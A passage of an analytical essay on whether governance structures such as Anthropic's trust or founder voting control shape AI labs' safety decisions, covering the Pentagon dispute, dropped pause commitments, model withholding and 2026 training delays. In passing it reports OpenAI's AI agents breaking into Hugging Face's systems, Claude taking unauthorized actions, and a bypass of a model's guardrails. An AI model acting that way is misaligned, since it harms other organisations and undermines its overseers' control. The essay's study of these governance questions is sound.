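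Meta's recent history shows how far a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors. In 2022 its share price fell by almost two-thirds, partly because Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. That October the investment firm Altimeter urged him in an open letter to cut staff costs by at least 20% and limit spending on the virtual "metaverse" to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later Meta dismissed 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. But its virtual reality division lost $16 billion in 2023, more than in 2022.

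Investors without enough votes to remove a single director may therefore have helped push Zuckerberg into large job cuts, although advertising revenue was also falling. But they could not make him give up the project he cared about most. A founder in his position could protect a safety team in the same way or cut it along with everything else, depending on how much they cared about safety.

### Two labs whose founders had left OpenAI

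Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati saw OpenAI's nonprofit board collapse in 2023, which gave them good reason to doubt that a guardian body would work. Both later founded their own labs. In the paper Gioino covered, Fried and Reiter note that neither founder gave such a body power over the new company.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, and that this plan would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. Without customers, it can't lose sales by being careful. But the plan isn't a mission lock, because the managers can abandon it at any time. Without revenue, the company would also depend entirely on investors once its cash ran low.

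Safe Superintelligence has disclosed very little about who controls its votes. In 2025 it reportedly turned down a takeover offer from Meta. Meta then hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Sutskever replaced him. The refusal suggests that investors either couldn't force a sale or didn't want one.

**Thinking Machines Lab**, Murati's company, was close to raising $2 billion in 2025 from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the proposed terms would give Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors would have four in total.

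The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the usual votes, as Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, reported. If the founders owned just 5% of the stock, they would have 84% of the votes:

5 × 100 ÷ (5 × 100 + 95) ≈ 84%

One investor, Greg Sands, told Garfinkle that the board provision solves a real problem. Each funding round tends to add an investor to the board, until investors can outvote the founders. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, objected that a board can't do its main job of checking major decisions if one person wins every vote. Both points are right, and both apply equally to safety. Murati's vote would let her overrule investors who push to release a dangerous model, but also a worried director who tries to stop the release.

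Investors may have accepted these terms because they expected to get their money back even if the company failed. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures suggested that a company such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars just to hire the team. That protection shrinks when people leave, and *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reports that a third of the team had left by November 2026, some of them for Meta.

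The company was then preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs use, was in talks in September to supply about half of a round of $5 billion to $6 billion. Garfinkle points out that if a company's results are mediocre, investors in later rounds will ask for more conventional terms. Murati's control therefore depends on her being able to refuse those terms.

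In June 2026 Murati argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The following month her company released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so an oversight body that, like Anthropic's trust, could only replace directors afterwards would be of little use against such a release.

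### Who could stop a risky but profitable release

| Lab | Who could stop the release | Who could remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, or Koray Kavukcuoglu with his support | Alphabet's board, which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin can elect with just over half of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Musk, through his Class B shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg elects |
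| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | Probably only the founders together, if the reported terms took effect |
| Safe Superintelligence | Presumably Ilya Sutskever | Not public |

Any of these people could probably withhold a model faster than Anthropic's trust could, because they wouldn't have to recruit new directors first. But if one of them decided to release it, only a government could legally stop them. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, though they would need to know about the danger and agree on it.

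Differences in how carefully the labs behave may not be the effect of a mission lock, because founders choose their company's structure. Anthropic's founders set up a trust because they were already worried about AI, and they would probably have run a fairly cautious company without one. Musk let xAI's benefit status go, so he might have paid little attention to a guardian's advice.

The labs also have different products and customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which will pay for a model that keeps their data safe. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it can give a model away and lose very little revenue. Google can delay a model because it has other profitable products, but a delay doesn't prove that a lab was being careful. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, and Nolan describes the delays as a sign that Google was struggling to keep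 up.

A better test would follow one lab through a change in its structure while its founders and products stayed the same. xAI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 come closest, but both were also growing quickly, raising billions of dollars, and releasing much more capable models, any of which could have changed their behavior.

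## What labs did when safety had a price

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each faced several decisions in which safety or the mission seemed to conflict with revenue. We can often find out what such a decision cost, but it is much harder to tell whether a guardian influenced it.

### How to tell whether a lock made a difference

Suppose the charity for deaf people elects most of Ines's board, and five years later her hearing aids still cost $200. The charity may deserve the credit, but Ines wanted a low price before the charity had any power. The clearest evidence of the charity's influence would be a public vote in which its directors rejected her proposal to charge $2,000. If she dropped the idea because she knew how they would vote, the charity's control of the board would have worked just as well, but outsiders would never hear about it.

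A cautious decision is therefore evidence for a lock only if the company would have been less likely to make it without one. Suppose we start out thinking there is an even chance that Anthropic's trust has any real effect. Suppose also that founders as worried about AI as Anthropic's would delay a dangerous model 80% of the time on their own, and 90% of the time with an effective trust. Seeing one delay should raise our estimate from 50% to only 53%:

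0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the founders release the model anyway, the estimated chance that the guardian is effective should fall to 33%. If a chief executive would delay only 10% of the time alone but 60% of the time under an effective guardian, one delay would raise the estimate to 86%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. When founders are already cautious, their good decisions are weak evidence that the guardian is effective, and their bad decisions are stronger evidence that it isn't.

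The directors elected by Anthropic's trust held a board majority only briefly, in the spring of 2026. For most of the decisions below, the trustees could advise managers or fill vacancies, but their directors couldn't outvote the other directors.

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 Anthropic asked the US Defense Department to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, as Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) recounts. Dario Amodei would not give way, and the Pentagon carried out its threat.

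The contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon could have solved the problem by canceling the contract. The label was a much greater danger to Anthropic because it could drive away every company that sells to the military.

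Investors tried to calm the dispute. According to The Star's *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Amodei discussed it with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors also approached people they knew in the administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Anthropic's AI across all Pentagon contractors. No investor is known to have threatened to withhold money or to have told Anthropic to drop its two limits.

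Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic's best-known backers said very little in public. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Investors also disagreed about how much damage the dispute could do, which would have made it harder for them to press Amodei together.

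Some investors were still unhappy in August. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports complaints that Amodei wouldn't listen even to experienced technology executives about threats as serious as this one. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

These complaints are good evidence that investors wanted Amodei to behave differently and didn't get their way. They do little to show that the trust was the reason, since the investors blamed his temperament and no trustee is known to have taken part. Anthropic's share structure may have helped indirectly, because Amazon had no vote and other investors chose only one director, but Amodei gave no sign that he would have yielded to shareholders with more power.

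Refusing the Pentagon also had commercial advantages. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that it could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before its IPO. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any loss of customers was small compared with its growth. But Amodei couldn't have known in February how small the loss would be, and a company's willingness to make a sacrifice depends on what it expects to lose.

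Anthropic's legal challenge had mixed results. In August 2026, a federal judge in Northern California called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). That court doesn't hear appeals from California, so it did not overturn the August ruling, but its decision left Anthropic shut out of military contracts. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

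### Dropping the promise to pause

In the same week that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up the safety promise that could have cost it the most money. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

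Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduces a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review, and puts its commitments about competitors in an appendix. Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, and a lab in a close race can easily doubt that it is leading.

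Anthropic had been loosening the policy for some time. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its standard for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that the company no longer had to guard against theft by certain insiders. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

The change in February cost Anthropic nothing at the time and spared it a possibly enormous cost later. If the company had needed to stop training for six months while OpenAI and Google carried on, it could have lost many of its customers. Semafor reported that an executive gave roughly this explanation, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings from two years of experience.

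Competition is enough to explain the change, and there is no evidence that investors asked for it. It did suit them, because Anthropic was a few months from filing for an IPO and a promise to stop work under certain conditions would have been awkward to explain to buyers.

Under the previous version, the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The public doesn't know what the trustees advised. They may have agreed that a pause by one lab would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, or they may have objected and lost because their directors did not yet have a majority. Either way, the trust's job is to defend the mission when the stakes are extreme, and it did not preserve the promise that applied most directly to such a situation. This counts against the trust more than the stand against the Pentagon counts in its favor.

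### Mythos and Amazon's warning

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos, from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. At first, only selected organizations could use it, to repair their own systems. Anthropic's founders say this cost substantial revenue. Masnick, a technology writer, thinks the announcement was somewhere between appropriate caution and marketing hype. A company can be cautious and promote its model at the same time, because saying a model is too powerful to sell is also effective advertising.

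In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted companies and a version with extra guardrails, Fable 5, to everyone else. About a week later the US government imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic took them offline until July 1. Someone had found a way around the guardrails, and Masnick reports that Amazon had told the government about it.

This was an odd form of investor pressure, because Amazon's warning helped stop sales that it stood to gain from, both as an investor in Anthropic and as a seller of its models. Amazon may have been worried about security or about its own relations with Washington. In this case, one of Anthropic's largest investors did more to take a risky model off the market than any guardian is known to have done.

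### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people talking to a chatbot for longer and to learn more about them, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous in the way that better hacking skills do. In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, and the tests began in February.

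Anthropic responded with a mocking Super Bowl commercial and a promise to keep Claude free of advertising. Huxiu reports that business contracts bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so the promise cost it little. OpenAI has a huge number of users who pay nothing and cost money to serve. If Anthropic had OpenAI's customers, it might well have sold advertisements too.

OpenAI reasonably argues that advertising serves its mission because it pays for free access to AI for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. But this argument is hard to separate from the company's need for money. OpenAI was about to close a $122 billion funding round, and a new source of income would have made it more attractive to investors, although no investor is known to have demanded advertising.

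The OpenAI Foundation is not known to have objected to the advertising. Its directors are required to ignore profit only on questions of safety and security, and OpenAI could treat advertising as an ordinary commercial matter. Advertising might still affect safety later, if the company found that it sold fewer ads when its chatbot was more cautious.

### Safety work at OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

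In April 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, while testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI said automated tests let it work faster. That month it also revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic added a similar provision about competitors ten months later.

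OpenAI also dissolved four safety-focused teams over about two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The last was the Preparedness team, which OpenAI closed shortly before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because its members may continue it elsewhere in the company. Headcount and compute figures for safety work would be better evidence than a list of closed teams.

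On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had introduced new safety practices after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman said the company had always intended to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI later disclosed other safety incidents and wrote to California's governor supporting stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

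OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much business because of the pause. By late October customers were using Astra, and Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others.

OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a release and could have ordered the pause, but there is no public account of it doing so. Any company whose software had just attacked another business would have had good reasons to slow down, including the risk of lawsuits, government investigations, and losing customers who feared an attack on their own systems. OpenAI was also preparing for an IPO, and another incident could have scared off investors.

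Anthropic's behavior that month makes a common cause more likely. On August 14 it insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

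Within a few weeks both labs had slowed some of their work, although one answered to a nonprofit and the other to a trust. The simplest explanation is that their models' behavior had alarmed them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

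In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The company kept preparing for its IPO. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. According to Huxiu, people familiar with Anthropic's thinking told reporters that going public would serve safety by bringing more disclosure and outside scrutiny.

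On November 30, shortly after the IPO, Amodei announced several further measures:

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse.
- It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models.
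- It was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security.

Anthropic's pretraining delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could extend the delay if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by January.

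Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a much smaller figure. His group, the AI Futures Project, uses a model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. The group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

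The group expects the waiting period to matter more, because it would apply to each new model instead of only once.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

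These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that labs keep to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted its version only as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even that offer almost too inadequate for words. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude were released before AI became extremely dangerous, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

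Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a lab can fall six weeks behind its rivals on one model without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. Even if the delay didn't postpone that arrival, it could improve safety by giving Anthropic six more weeks to work on protecting a powerful model from theft before creating it, but it gives society almost no extra time to prepare.

If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the delay was also cheap. The earlier illustration put the cost of a complete six-week halt at about $17 billion. If Anthropic lost only two and a half days of progress, the same sum gives:

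$1.5 trillion × 10% × 2.5/365 ≈ $1 billion

That is about 6 cents on an $83 share. The pause on general releases may cost more, because Anthropic has already paid to develop those models and can't yet sell them widely. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models already on sale are not affected.

No investors are known to have opposed any of this. The shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, then rose to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A chief executive afraid of the stock market would probably not have announced a delay so soon after that dip. But Amodei described the decision only as recent, so Anthropic may have made it before going public.

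Skeptics have other explanations. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was presenting a natural gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so shareholders could want it for commercial reasons alone. The company was also under heavy criticism. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO, a few days after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

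The staff transfers are the best evidence that the delay is real. Moving senior people off the teams that build models slows those teams, and hundreds of employees would know if it hadn't happened. The transfers are evidence that Anthropic's managers meant what they said, but they don't show that the trust influenced those managers, since the trustees are not known to have asked for the delay.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

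Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the nonprofit Encode, set out his case against Anthropic in October 2026. His list included the end of the promise to pause, the company's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with his own list of choices that had been "very costly to us commercially", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces. He mentioned:

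- supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular
- strict filters against biological weapons
- the delay to Mythos
- the clash with the Pentagon
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public can't always see. Amodei conceded that the company had handled some items on Calvin's list badly. He defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

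None of the sacrifices Amodei listed was a decision by the trust. He attributed Anthropic's record to the race to the top, a strategy its leaders had held for many years. Anthropic was about to sell shares on the promise that its governance would protect the mission, so he had good reason to credit the trust if it had changed the company's decisions. His explanation suggests that the founders would have made most of the same choices without the trust.

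Confidential advice could still have affected any of these decisions. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay became public only because Elon Musk sued. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath. They could provide better evidence by publishing, perhaps a year later, which decisions they questioned and how managers responded. January's decision on whether to start training would be a good first case, because Anthropic's managers will have to judge whether their own security work is good enough while rivals keep building.
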